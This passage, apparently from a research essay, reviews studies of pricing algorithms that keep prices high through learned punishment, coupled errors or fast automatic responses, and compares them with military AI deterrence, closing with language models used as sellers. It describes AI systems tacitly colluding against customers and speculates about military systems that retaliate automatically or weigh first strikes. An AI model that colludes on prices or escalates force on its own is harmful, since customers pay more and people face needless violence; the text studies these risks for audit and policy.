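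After both stations adopted the software, the chance that a station would respond to its rival's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. The chance of a quick response to a price rise did not increase. The station that was usually more expensive also stopped undercutting the cheaper one. Such undercutting happened on about 10% of days in markets without adopters, and the estimated fall of 13 percentage points was more than enough to eliminate it.

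Assad and colleagues infer that each program learned from the other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable. Quick replies would have this effect, because a station that cuts its price has an hour to win customers if its rival takes an hour to respond, but only five minutes if the rival matches the cut in five. In the formula for restraint, quicker replies shorten each round, which brings the discount factor, δ, close to 1.

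Matching a rival's price cut is at most a mild punishment. It removes the gain from undercutting but need not leave the rival much worse off than before. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the attacker afterwards. The German stations' responses are closer to denial. A military counterpart would be a network that shuts out an intruder within minutes, and it would work without any threat of escalation.

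Stations could also match each other's price cuts without colluding, as competing shops often do. Two programs that receive the same wholesale prices and traffic data might cut prices at almost the same moment without reacting to each other. Shared data would not easily explain why quick replies to price rises did not increase. Part of the result is built into the method, since a faster response to rivals was one of the three signs the economists used to identify adopters. However, the higher margins remained when they used only the number and size of price changes.

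### Had the software learned to collude?

Assad and colleagues saw neither the pricing programs nor a list of customers. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in Germany since that summer. Harrington (2024) describes the software as widely adopted there, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

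The published description of a2i's program gives only limited support to the idea of learned threats. The program collects data on prices, sales and traffic, uses a neural network to predict results, and sets prices to meet the owner's goals. Its inputs include rivals' prices, but it has no explicit model of how rivals behave. The description does not mention random experimentation, which is how Calvano and colleagues' programs discovered retaliation. A program that only learns from rivals' past behaviour and chooses the best price for the moment cannot reach a collusive equilibrium, but one that plans a sequence of prices might. The example a2i has published suggests that its program plans ahead through the day.

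Restraint could also have come from the software's designers. Suppliers advertised that their products would help stations avoid price wars, and one reported that 80–90% of owners kept the default settings. If the designers built it in, the German case is evidence that automated restraint can work in a real market, but not that programs learn it on their own.

Two stations may also have bought the same program. Clark and Ershov warn that a shared supplier could act as a hub, drawing data from both stations and coordinating their prices. They recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out how often this happens. The distinction matters greatly for deterrence because opposing armed forces are unlikely to buy their command software from the same company, let alone send it live data. Restraint that depended on a common supplier would therefore have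 no military counterpart.

In 2015, before the software arrived, Shell began to match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes for customers with a loyalty card. Two studies found that this raised average prices. The economists repeated their analysis without markets that contained a Shell station, and the main results held.

The other feature, mandatory price reporting, is harder to set aside because it covered the whole country. Since August 2013, German stations have had to report each price change within a minute to a public authority, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. Websites, phone apps and car navigation systems then show the price to drivers. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the system also lets every station see what its rivals charge.

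Stations without the software were under the same price-disclosure rules, so public prices alone cannot explain why margins rose at stations that adopted it, though public prices may still have been necessary for the rise. The study cannot show how the programs would have responded to reports of a rival's price cuts that were hours late or false, and military systems would face both problems.

### Coordination by people

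Petrol sellers can coordinate without software that learns. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) describes an Australian city where margins rose over about three years. The dominant companies led price rises and experimented with prices until rivals had a recognisable pattern to follow. This is close to what Schelling thought rivals do when they cannot talk. *How do Consumers Respond to Gasoline Price Cycles?* (Byrne, Leslie and Ware, 2015) found that stations in Ontario also used coordinated pricing strategies that caused large daily price swings.

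Assad and colleagues compare the German delay to the slow Australian transition and to cartels in vitamins and Canadian bread, which also took a long time to raise prices. But if people need years to coordinate, a one-year delay does not by itself show that machines were learning. Managers may have spent that year working out how to use the software, or noticing that price cuts no longer won customers.

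People can also undo the higher prices that pricing programs achieve. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which one treatment let participants choose whether to hand their pricing to an algorithm. Prices in that treatment started higher than in the others but fell in later games, because participants overrode the algorithm or undercut rivals who relied on it. Fewer participants then adopted it. A commander who can overrule a restrained military AI system might likewise do so if the other side's restraint offers an opening.

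German petrol margins have since risen because of a pricing rule rather than new software. On 1 April 2026, after war in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices, Germany limited stations to one price rise a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. Economists at two German institutes compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) reports that petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre, though the effect weakened over time, and that there was no significant effect for diesel. The rise in petrol margins was larger than the 3.2 cents in markets with two adopters of pricing software.

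The rule applied everywhere at once, which left no unaffected German stations for comparison, and the war makes the result harder to interpret. The rule may have discouraged price cuts, because a station that cuts in the afternoon cannot reverse the cut until the next day. It also gave every station the same moment to raise its price. Either effect may have weakened competition without any program learning a threat.

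### Why calm does not reveal its cause

A threat that prevents every attack leaves no direct evidence that it worked. Suppose two countries have been at peace for 30 years, either because each fears the other's retaliation or because neither ever wanted to attack. If both explanations imply a 1% chance of war each year, the probability of 30 years of peace is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, under either. The peaceful record is then no reason to prefer one explanation to the other, and neither would further years of peace be.

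The explanations predict different results if a country loses its means of retaliating. If fear of retaliation keeps the peace, the country is in danger. If neither side wants to attack, little will happen. A government that credits deterrence when its opponent has no wish to attack will buy weapons it doesn't need. One that wrongly assumes its opponent has no wish to attack may give up the weapons that kept it safe.

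High petrol margins can have several causes. Assad and colleagues made progress in separating them by comparing stations with and without rivals, markets with one adopter and markets with two, and the months before and after adoption. They could also see what followed small price deviations, because stations still changed their prices several times a day.

Even this evidence becomes scarcer as stations undercut each other less. Once both stations had adopted the software, the more expensive one almost never undercut the cheaper one, so the economists had few cases in which to see how the cheaper one would respond. The remaining price cuts are also not random, since whatever leads one station to cut its price may lead its rival to do the same. Calvano and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing when the cut would happen.

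Military analysts might compare encounters between patrol drones before and after each side automated, but they would have only a handful of rivalries to study, compared with 1,300 local petrol markets. A petrol station also risks only a few cents a litre when it tests its rival, whereas similar data on major attacks would be too dangerous to collect.

Programs are easier to study than people in one respect, because a program's pricing rule is in its code, whereas a human seller's is hidden, as Clark and Ershov note. They suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before sellers use them, to see whether the programs respond to price cuts with a trigger strategy.

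## Does the learned punishment deter?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a test of this kind on the programs that Calvano and colleagues had studied. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same simulated market for two million rounds each, then switched learning off, which froze each program's policy, or decision rule. The price wars deterred the price cut that Calvano and colleagues had tried, but not the most profitable deviation available.

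When one program was forced to cut its price for one round, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. Prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006 pairs, after about five rounds on average. The first program gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 in the price war that followed. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

### A better way to cheat

In the forced-cut test, a program cuts its price once and then returns to its learned rule. A seller that set out to exploit its partner could instead keep cutting, hold a different price during the price war, or lead the partner into a situation where the partner's table happens to list a high price.

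Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the deviator's best plan exactly because the partner's rule was frozen. The deviator can choose among 15 prices in each of 225 possible situations, and the partner's table determines the profit and the next situation for every choice. A standard method called dynamic programming then calculates the value of each choice, assuming the deviator also makes the best choice in every later round.

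The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by up to 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing the best reply to their partner, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

A gain of 17.5% is more than simple undercutting would bring. Under the demand formula, if a rival always charged 1.78, a program that undercut it in every round would earn only about 10% more than by matching it. Many of the best plans therefore probably either led the rival to raise its price further first, or increased the profits of a program that had settled for a poor share.

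These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Calvano and colleagues, who found that both programs played best replies in about half of the sessions and that the average shortfall was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation measured what a program could gain by changing one choice and then returning to its old rule. A single change can gain nothing even when a longer plan would be profitable. But Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best reply to the rival's rule, which should include longer plans.

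Training could also explain part of the gap, since the audit stopped training after a fixed number of rounds and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to measure the gain precisely, but they make it unlikely that the training schedule explains the whole effect.

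A simpler example shows how a price war can mislead. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel reduce the market to two prices. Each shop earns about 0.34 a round if both prices are high and 0.22 if both are low. If one shop undercuts the other, it earns 0.37 and the other earns 0.12. Both shops charge the low price only after a round in which shop A undercut shop B.

The high prices in this market are not an equilibrium, because A never reacts to B's cuts. B can undercut in every round and earn 0.37 a round instead of 0.34. An experimenter who only forces A to undercut once would not see this. Both shops charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, so A earns 0.37 + 0.22 = 0.59 over two rounds instead of 0.68, which looks like a successful punishment.

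Den Boer and colleagues therefore want a definition of punishment that researchers can check session by session, because an average price path can hide sessions that behaved quite differently. They also want tests of permanent price cuts and rises. A complete test would have to cover every deviation by either seller. With two prices this is easy, since there are only 256 possible pairs of rules, but with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits. The best-plan calculation avoids this problem by taking one trained pair at a time. If the best plan against a partner does not raise a seller's profit, no other deviation can.

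In their own two-price simulations, den Boer and colleagues could identify every rule the programs learned. In about 41% of sessions, both programs learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which charges the high price after a round in which the prices matched and the low price otherwise. In another 2.4%, both learned permanent punishment. These are the only two equilibria in that market that include a punishment. But both programs charged the high price about 75% of the time, so these equilibria don't account for a good part of the high pricing.

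### Price rises start price wars too

If a program punishes its rival to protect high prices, it has no obvious reason to do so after the rival raises its price, since the rival loses customers and the program benefits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by forcing one program to charge the monopoly price for a single round. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program cut its own price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered just as they had when the first move was a price cut.

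Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, reported price wars after price rises. They also found that pricing algorithms may settle on outcomes that are worse for them than competition, and then punish departures from those outcomes.

The price wars could still be threats. A trigger strategy can punish any departure from the expected path, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. But it would be a serious defect in a military system, because a country that pulled back its patrols to calm a crisis would meet the same response as one that sent them forward.

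The structure of a frozen pair of programs helps explain why price cuts and rises have the same effect. Each program responds only to the last pair of prices, so the two programs' tables together assign exactly one next pair to each of the 225 possible pairs. Because the number of pairs is finite, the path from any starting point must eventually settle at one pair or in a repeating cycle. Mathematicians call this end state an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it are its basin.

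In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs (89%), all 225 starting points led to a single attractor. Prices in such a pair return to their usual level after any change, whether a cut or a rise, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl whichever way it is pushed. Calvano and colleagues found nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as a readiness to restart cooperation. The return alone doesn't show whether that interpretation or the marble comparison is better.

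To find out how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and disturbed their prices in the same way.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances after which prices returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of rounds to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of attractors | 1.1 | 3.4 |

Prices recovered most of the time even with untrained tables, so a recovery is weak evidence of a punishment scheme. Training made recovery faster and more reliable, and prices ended high more often.

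The researchers wrote two punishment rules by hand, using a table of this size. One punished a rival's price cut for as long as it lasted, the other punished it forever, and both worked as intended. The programs could therefore have represented such rules, but they learned something less orderly.

### The case for real punishment

Economists call collusion genuine if punishments and rewards keep prices high, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to discover that they could profit by undercutting (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025). In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) hold that their type of program, which experiments at random, learns genuine collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible, and attribute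 the difference to how, and how much, the programs experiment.

The argument that the algorithms punish price cuts begins with the overshooting after small forced cuts, when prices fell further before they recovered. This rules out a smooth drift back to the old price. But the steps in a table of 225 entries need not be smooth, so prices can fall before they rise even when no threat is involved.

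Still, the rival's price fell after a cut in 99% of the trained pairs, whereas random tables have no particular tendency to produce a price war. The algorithms had evidently learned to set low prices after a departure from the usual ones, which made a one-round cut unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this but call the deterrence incomplete.

Programs that put little weight on future profits (a low δ), and programs without memory, set near-competitive prices, which is harder to explain without threats. If high prices persisted only because programs failed to learn that price cuts were profitable, it is not clear why putting less weight on the future would help them learn it. However, δ also affects how fast the programs learn, which weakens this argument somewhat. The audit used only δ = 0.95, so it does not undermine this evidence.

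More capable programs might also learn better threats. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick replaced the table with neural networks, which can charge any price within a range and learn where to experiment instead of experimenting at random everywhere. Each of Frick's 100 sessions lasted 50,000 rounds, compared with the roughly one million that Calvano and colleagues' programs had needed. At one round an hour, 50,000 rounds would still take almost six years.

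At the end, 36% of the one-round price cuts that Frick tested were unprofitable. In those cases, the rival punished the cut for one round, and then both programs raised their prices step by step. When a cut was profitable, the gain was usually only hundredths of a percent.

The 36% is weaker evidence of deterrence than it seems, because 41% of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from undercutting. The average profit gain at the end was about 30%, below Frick's 40% benchmark for prices chosen uniformly at random, though about one in ten sessions exceeded 50%.

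Frick's main test, like the original one, covers only price cuts that last one round. Frick also repeated the cut for five rounds, and 83% of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained so. Cuts to other prices did no better on average. These checks go further than the original experiment, but Frick did not calculate the best plan against each partner, a step that changed the result for Q-learning. Frick also leaves rematching to future work.

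In one of Frick's sessions, prices climbed back to the high level after a small deviation, but after a larger one they fell and stayed near the competitive price. A military system with such a rule would return to restraint after a stray drone but respond to a major attack with lasting hostility. Strategists might well want that, but they would also want to know how large an attack would trigger the lasting response, and nobody had chosen the equivalent threshold in Frick's session.

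### Systems that meet as strangers

All the tests so far, except those with the random tables, paired each program with its training partner. Opposing armed forces do not train their systems together, so rematching programs with new partners is the more relevant test.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched pricing algorithms at random 2,000 times. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7% of the new pairs ended up with prices below the competitive level.

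The researchers also paired programs that had each settled on the same high price with their original partners. Their index fell to 0.138, almost exactly as low as the rest, even though they had already been charging the same price. Each program's table contained replies to its old partner's particular price moves, and the new partner moved differently.

This may be the most worrying result of the audit for deterrence. Two military systems could both have learned to hold fire in normal conditions, and inspectors could confirm that each does so. But after an unplanned incident, their learned responses would be incompatible, and the systems might not return to holding fire.

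In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn traced the same breakdown to overfitting, in which a system learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of something more general. Two of their pairs of programs reached the same high price but supported it with quite different punishments. When programs from different sessions met after they had stopped learning, prices stayed at the competitive level on average, however long they played.

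In another test, the new partner also had different costs from the old one. The collusive part of profits fell by 72% on average, although the researchers had set up the market so that the profits available from collusion stayed the same.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found, as Calvano and colleagues had, that programs that were not trained together can learn to collude again if they keep learning, even without new random choices, but it took a long time. Calvano and colleagues' rematched programs settled much faster than in their original training. This may be partly because they made no random choices, since two programs can hardly settle while both still make many.

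Armed forces would have reasons to freeze a system before fielding it, because one that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did in testing. But with frozen systems, there would be no recovery. If the systems kept learning in the field, the adjustment period would consist of real incidents.

Eschenbaum and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the programs' strategies by giving each program only its own last price as input, not its rival's. In markets with higher costs, these programs still learned to charge high prices, and the prices stayed almost unchanged when the programs were paired with rivals they had not trained against. Because each program had less information, it could no longer tailor its rule to one partner.

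But a program that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut. The stable prices probably come from what *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) calls self-punishment. A program can learn that cutting its price leads to further low prices of its own, and so avoid cutting regardless of what its rival does. A clever rival could therefore undercut such a program at will.

The remedy thus sacrifices deterrence for restraint that also works with unfamiliar opponents. A military system built this way would hold back out of habit, even when the enemy attacked, which no government would accept. Eschenbaum and colleagues also stress that rival firms would have to coordinate how they design their programs.

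An algorithm's partner can also be unfamiliar because it is human, not only because it was trained in a different session. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), pricing programs faced human sellers, and results varied greatly because people chose different strategies against them. A military system might face a human commander one day and another machine the next.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then matched their frozen programs with an opponent that does punish. It charged the cooperative price until the program undercut it, then switched permanently to the competitive price. Both started at the cooperative price, so a program only had to leave its price unchanged to maintain cooperation. Within four rounds, 77% of the 2,048 programs had undercut the opponent and ended cooperation.

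The most severe and consistent threat in the theory of repeated games failed against these programs three times out of four because they had no means of recognising it. The opponent was new to them, and the starting prices were not necessarily those they had settled on with their own partners, so their tables may have held little useful information about the situation. A deterrent has to work in these conditions, because a state that builds a credible threat expects it to restrain an enemy that has never experienced it.

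Programs that can reason about an unfamiliar opponent might do better. The language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) produced text expressing concern about price wars, and this tendency, unlike a table of prices, may carry over to new opponents.

### Restraint that nobody has tested

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point to the way experimentation fades to explain why the programs did not find a better plan, though one was available to nearly all of them. As random choices become rare, the two programs spend almost all their time near their usual prices. Their table entries for other situations rest on a few visits, many of them from a time when the partner was still behaving erratically. By the time one program has a stable rule that the other could exploit, the other has mostly stopped experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* describes play as locked in at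 fixed prices once experimentation ends.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this explanation by adding more prices while keeping the training time the same, which spreads the programs' experiments over more situations and should weaken coordination. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. This supports their account of how the programs find high prices, but by itself it is weak evidence about whether threats keep prices high.

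They suggest, but have not proved, that the trained programs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, where each player's expectations match everything it observes but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because each player's choice must be the best reply to what the other would actually do, including in response to moves that nobody makes.

Suppose two countries share a disputed border. Each believes that crossing it would bring full-scale war, so neither crosses. If one of them would in fact respond only with a diplomatic protest, the other's belief is false. But that belief fits everything that has happened, and nothing will correct it as long as neither country crosses.

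One could object that this is still deterrence. A bluff keeps the peace if the enemy believes it, and a program whose table assigns attacking a low value holds back whether or not that value is correct. Deterrence has always depended on expectations, which governments can seldom check.

Restraint enforced by punishment survives a test, because a rival that attacks ends up worse off and has a reason to stop. If restraint has lasted only because neither system has tried attacking, the first experiment can end it, and a system may experiment without any hostile intent. Routine retraining would be enough if it brought back random choices, as would an accident that happened to benefit the side that caused it.

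Espionage would also affect the two kinds of restraint differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso needed a copy of the partner's frozen rule to find the plan that gained 17.5%, but with it they could do the calculation without making any moves in the market. An enemy that stole a copy of a military system could likewise search for the best attack in private. If the system's threats were sound, the search would give the enemy another reason to hold back, and the owner might even gain by letting the enemy examine the system. If the threats were hollow, the enemy would learn that without causing an incident that could warn the owner.

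The owner can run the same search first, without access to the enemy's system, because the search measures how well an attacker could do against the owner's own. An exact answer was possible for a table of 225 situations but would be infeasible for a large neural network. Designers could instead train attacking programs against their frozen system and see whether any of them gained by attacking. One successful attacker would prove that the system can be exploited, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that it can't. The designers would also have to decide what counts as a gain for the enemy. In a market, the gain is profit, but a government can badly misjudge what its rival is willing to lose.

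## High prices without threats

A program that keeps no record of earlier rounds cannot punish a rival, and one that gives no weight to future profit cannot be deterred by punishment. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulated sellers with both limitations and still found high prices.

Two sellers offered the same product, which cost them 2 per unit. Every customer bought from the cheaper seller unless it charged more than 10. The monopoly price was therefore 10, and the competitive price was 2.03 or 2.13. Across 100 runs, prices settled at a median of 8.34, and the lowest was 5.06.

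Each program kept one estimate for each of 100 prices, charged the price with the highest estimate, and then updated only that estimate. All the estimates started above any possible profit, so each price earned less than its estimate and the program moved on to another. Eventually both programs charged the same price after their estimates for every other price had fallen below the profit from half the market at that price. Both then kept charging it. Charging slightly less would have nearly doubled a seller's profit, but the estimate for that lower price came from earlier rounds when the rival had charged even less, so it was too low for the program to try that price again.

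Calvano and colleagues' programs without memory set near-competitive prices, but they experimented far more than Asker and colleagues' programs. When Asker and colleagues added 10,000 rounds of experimenting, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. The median price was 4.15 even at the heaviest setting, where programs still chose at random 40% of the time at the end of those rounds. Adding sellers lowered prices more. With three sellers the median was 2.84, and with ten almost every run ended at the competitive price.

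### Errors that move together

Experimenting can fail because the two programs' errors become linked. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this link spontaneous coupling.

In one of their examples, two sellers with no costs can charge 2 or 0.5. Each earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. Suppose that after charging a price, each program moves its profit estimate for that price 5% of the way towards the profit it made. The starting estimates in the table are invented. Program A's occasional experiments with the low price have just pushed its estimate for the low price above its estimate for the high price.

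| | A's high price | A's low price | B's high price | B's low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| After round 1 (A undercuts B) | 1.000 | 1.022 | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| After round 2 (both charge the low price) | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| After round 3 (both charge the low price) | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.950 | 0.936 |

The price war has lowered both programs' estimates for the low price, while their estimates for the high price still reflect rounds in which both charged it. The high price now has the higher estimate in both programs, so both return to it in round 4. If A had returned alone, it would have earned nothing and its estimate for the high price would have fallen. Because both return together, neither program's estimate falls in this way. The timing is not always this exact, but the cycle repeats whenever experiments raise the estimate for the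 low price above the estimate for the high price again.

B cut its price only because the high price had stopped paying, and neither program kept its price high to avoid a price war. But an observer would see a price cut, an immediate response and then a return to high prices, which looks like punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the outcome is indistinguishable from that of sellers who punish each other on imperfect information.

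They also worked out how much experimenting would break the link in a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players has $2 and can put it into a pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally. With g = 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both contribute, while a player who keeps the money when the other contributes gets $3.80. Cooperation disappears if the programs choose at random in at least this share of rounds:

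1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8 the threshold share is two-thirds, whereas studies usually use a tenth or less. The proof covers a smoothed version of the game in which both programs start with the same estimates, and even below the threshold some starting points lead to defection. Simulations without these restrictions showed similar cycles.

Coupling can also lead algorithms to divide up a market. In another simulation, two advertisers chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was always the better choice in a single round, but in 18 of 50 runs each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand name. This raised their expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 a round.

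### Learning from prices not charged

Asker and colleagues removed the high prices by having the programs also learn from prices they had not charged. After each round, a program calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price and updated all 100 estimates. Prices then fell to 2.13 in all 100 runs, after about 105 rounds.

This works because, in rounds 2 and 3 of the table, a program making this calculation would find that the high price would have earned nothing. Its estimate for that price would keep falling as long as the price war lasted, so the programs would have no reason to raise their prices again. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that if a program of this family learns about all its actions at the same speed, it will find any action that is best no matter what the rival does.

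The full calculation requires the rival's price and a model of how customers respond, but a much cruder model had much of the same effect. When Asker and colleagues gave programs only the rule that a seller cannot sell more by charging more, prices settled between 2.03 and 3.84.

Calculating forgone profits did not restore competition when the programs also remembered the last round's prices and valued future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The median price was 6.25, compared with 10 for programs that learned only from the prices they charged, while the highest competitive price was 2.51. A program could calculate the immediate profit from a price cut but not the profit in later rounds. Its estimate of that later profit still depended on early trials or arbitrary starting values, and could be low enough to keep prices high.

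Asker and colleagues also tested programs that remembered past prices, learned only from the prices they had charged themselves, and put no weight on the future. Their median price was 8.75, so most of the rise above the competitive level did not require the programs to take future retaliation into account.

### Leaving the rival out of the estimate

Programs can also make the same mistake when they estimate demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, ignoring rivals' prices, and then charge the price that looks most profitable on that line.

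Suppose a seller's sales are 6 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, and neither seller has costs. The competitive price is 2 and the monopoly price is 3. If the two prices have been rising and falling together, a seller appears to lose only one sale, instead of two, when it raises its price by 1, because the rival's increase adds one back. The seller therefore estimates its sales as 6 − its own price, which makes 3 look like the best price. Each seller charges the monopoly price because it has underestimated how many sales it would lose by raising its price alone.

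The sellers in the model first choose prices independently and at random, so their prices are uncorrelated at the start. If their average starting prices are similar, and either both above or both below the competitive price, their pricing programs then move prices in the same direction, which creates a lasting correlation. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages meet this condition. Even two sellers that start with the same average below the competitive price can end up at the monopoly price, given small initial variations and enough time.

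Simulations with less restrictive assumptions, based on rental housing in Boston, also produced prices above the competitive level. But Baek and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers in which sellers that keep varying their prices independently reach the competitive price, unless something else links them.

### A seller that ignores its rival

All these programs made mistakes that a better program could have exploited. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that near-monopoly prices can persist even when neither seller could gain noticeably by switching to another program.

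One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, a standard kind of learning program. In the long run, it earns on average at least as much as it would have by charging any single price throughout. The other seller draws its price at random each round from fixed probabilities, so it never reacts to its rival and cannot punish it.

Suppose prices lie between 0 and 1, sellers have no costs, and one customer per round buys from the cheaper seller. If the random seller is equally likely to charge any price, a learner charging p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25. The random seller makes the sale half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. The customer pays 0.375 on average, while the competitive price is close to 0, although neither seller has threatened the other.

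The random seller can do better by choosing high prices more often. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best probabilities numerically and found that each seller earned about 0.37 and the customer paid about 0.74. To do this, the random seller must charge more than 0.5 about 74% of the time and more than 0.9 about 41% of the time. The learner then earns about 0.37 whether it charges 0.5 or 0.9, and a small adjustment to the probabilities makes a price near the top the learner's best choice. The random seller makes its sales when it draws a price lower than the learner's.

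The random seller could earn more for a while by constantly undercutting the learner, but the learner would then lower its own prices. If the learner uses a stricter no-swap-regret algorithm, which also could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another, no other program would earn the random seller noticeably more in the long run. The learner is also responding as well as it can to the random seller's fixed probabilities, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

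The computer scientist Jason Hartline told Quanta Magazine that this is not collusion, because collusion takes two. In the example with equal probabilities, the random seller earns 0.125 a round, but always charging just under 0.5 would have earned it almost 0.5 against the prices the learner actually charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that an audit for this kind of shortfall, called regret, would catch the random seller, and that two sellers cannot both pass a strict version of the audit while prices stay high. This objection is mainly about which seller to blame, and the customer pays the high price either way.

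### Raising prices by reacting faster

Speed can raise prices too. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one did so daily and two weekly. The daily one charged 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and the weekly ones charged about 30% more.

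These gaps could have other causes, but they match Brown and MacKay's model. A slow seller expects a fast rival to respond to any price it posts, so it has less to gain from a low price and charges more. The fast seller can then raise its own price and still be cheaper. It responds this way because it is most profitable, not to punish its rival. In a simulation fitted to the retailers' data, differences in speed and automation raised average prices by 5%.

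Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, add a threat. The fast seller commits to automatically undercutting its rival if the rival charges less than a target price. The threat matters even to a rival that cares only about profit in the current round, because the response comes before that round ends.

The two shops from the start of the report show how fast the response must be. A shop earns 3 if both keep the high price, 5 while it undercuts its rival, and 1 after the rival responds. If the response is in effect for a share s of the round, undercutting earns 5(1 − s) + s. This is no better than 3 when s is at least 0.5, so a response within the first half of the round deters even a shop that ignores future rounds, whereas deterrence in the repeated game required patient shops.

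The rival does not have to know about the rule. If it experiments with its price and observes only its own profits, the automatic response makes price cuts look ineffective and pushes the rival towards higher prices.

### Calm without deterrence

This research most directly suggests that two military systems might hold fire even though neither deters the other. Both might have trained in similar simulators, where their early, clumsy attacks failed and they learned to assign attacking a low value that later training never corrected. Or their designers might never have let them try attacking. They might also stay out of each other's areas, as the advertisers did, which would look like respect for a defended border.

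A shared blind spot like the one in Baek and colleagues' model could have the same effect. Suppose two systems each estimate how their own patrols affect the number of border incidents, but ignore the other side's patrols. If both sides have been reducing patrols together, each system will overestimate how much its own restraint reduces incidents, which will favour further restraint. Better analysis would correct this error and so remove some of the restraint.

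Such a calm might end if just one side upgraded. In Asker and colleagues' market, prices averaged about 8.12 when both programs learned only from the prices they charged, but 2.13 if even one calculated what other prices would have earned. Sellers that foresaw this would have no reason to upgrade. Governments might upgrade anyway, because asking what an attack would have achieved is a normal part of military planning. If a first strike could disarm the enemy, the side that upgraded might gain from ending the calm.

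Asker and colleagues' programs held the rival's price fixed when they calculated what another price would have earned. If the upgraded military system did the same, it would evaluate attacks as if the enemy would never respond, and could rate them as worthwhile even if retaliation were certain. Its designers would need to include the enemy's likely response in the calculation.

Restraint based on an automatic retaliation rule would survive a rival's upgrade, as long as the rule's owner announced it and could carry it out. The announcement matters more in war than in a market because a state that didn't know about the rule would have to attack to learn about it, whereas Brown and MacKay's uninformed seller can learn by cutting its price a few times.

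However, such a rule does not necessarily produce mutual restraint. In the pricing model, the fast seller can earn more than its share of the profits from collusion, and customers can be worse off than if the two sellers had colluded. A state with much faster forces might use automatic retaliation to dictate terms as well as to prevent attacks. Its rival would then have a strong reason to automate its own response.

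## Language models as sellers

The learning programs described so far began with no information about markets. Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn that a price cut brings a price war, and their restraint broke down when researchers paired them with programs trained in other sessions. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a huge amount of text before it sets its first price. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, point out that this text includes textbook accounts of competition among a few sellers. From the first round, the model can therefore draw on what people have written about price wars and retaliation.

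This might remove two obstacles to restraint between military systems. The systems would not have to fight thousands of times to learn that fighting is damaging, and two systems built in different countries might start with similar expectations. Experiments with language models as sellers give good support for the first point, but their results are much less encouraging when different systems interact.

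### High prices from plain instructions

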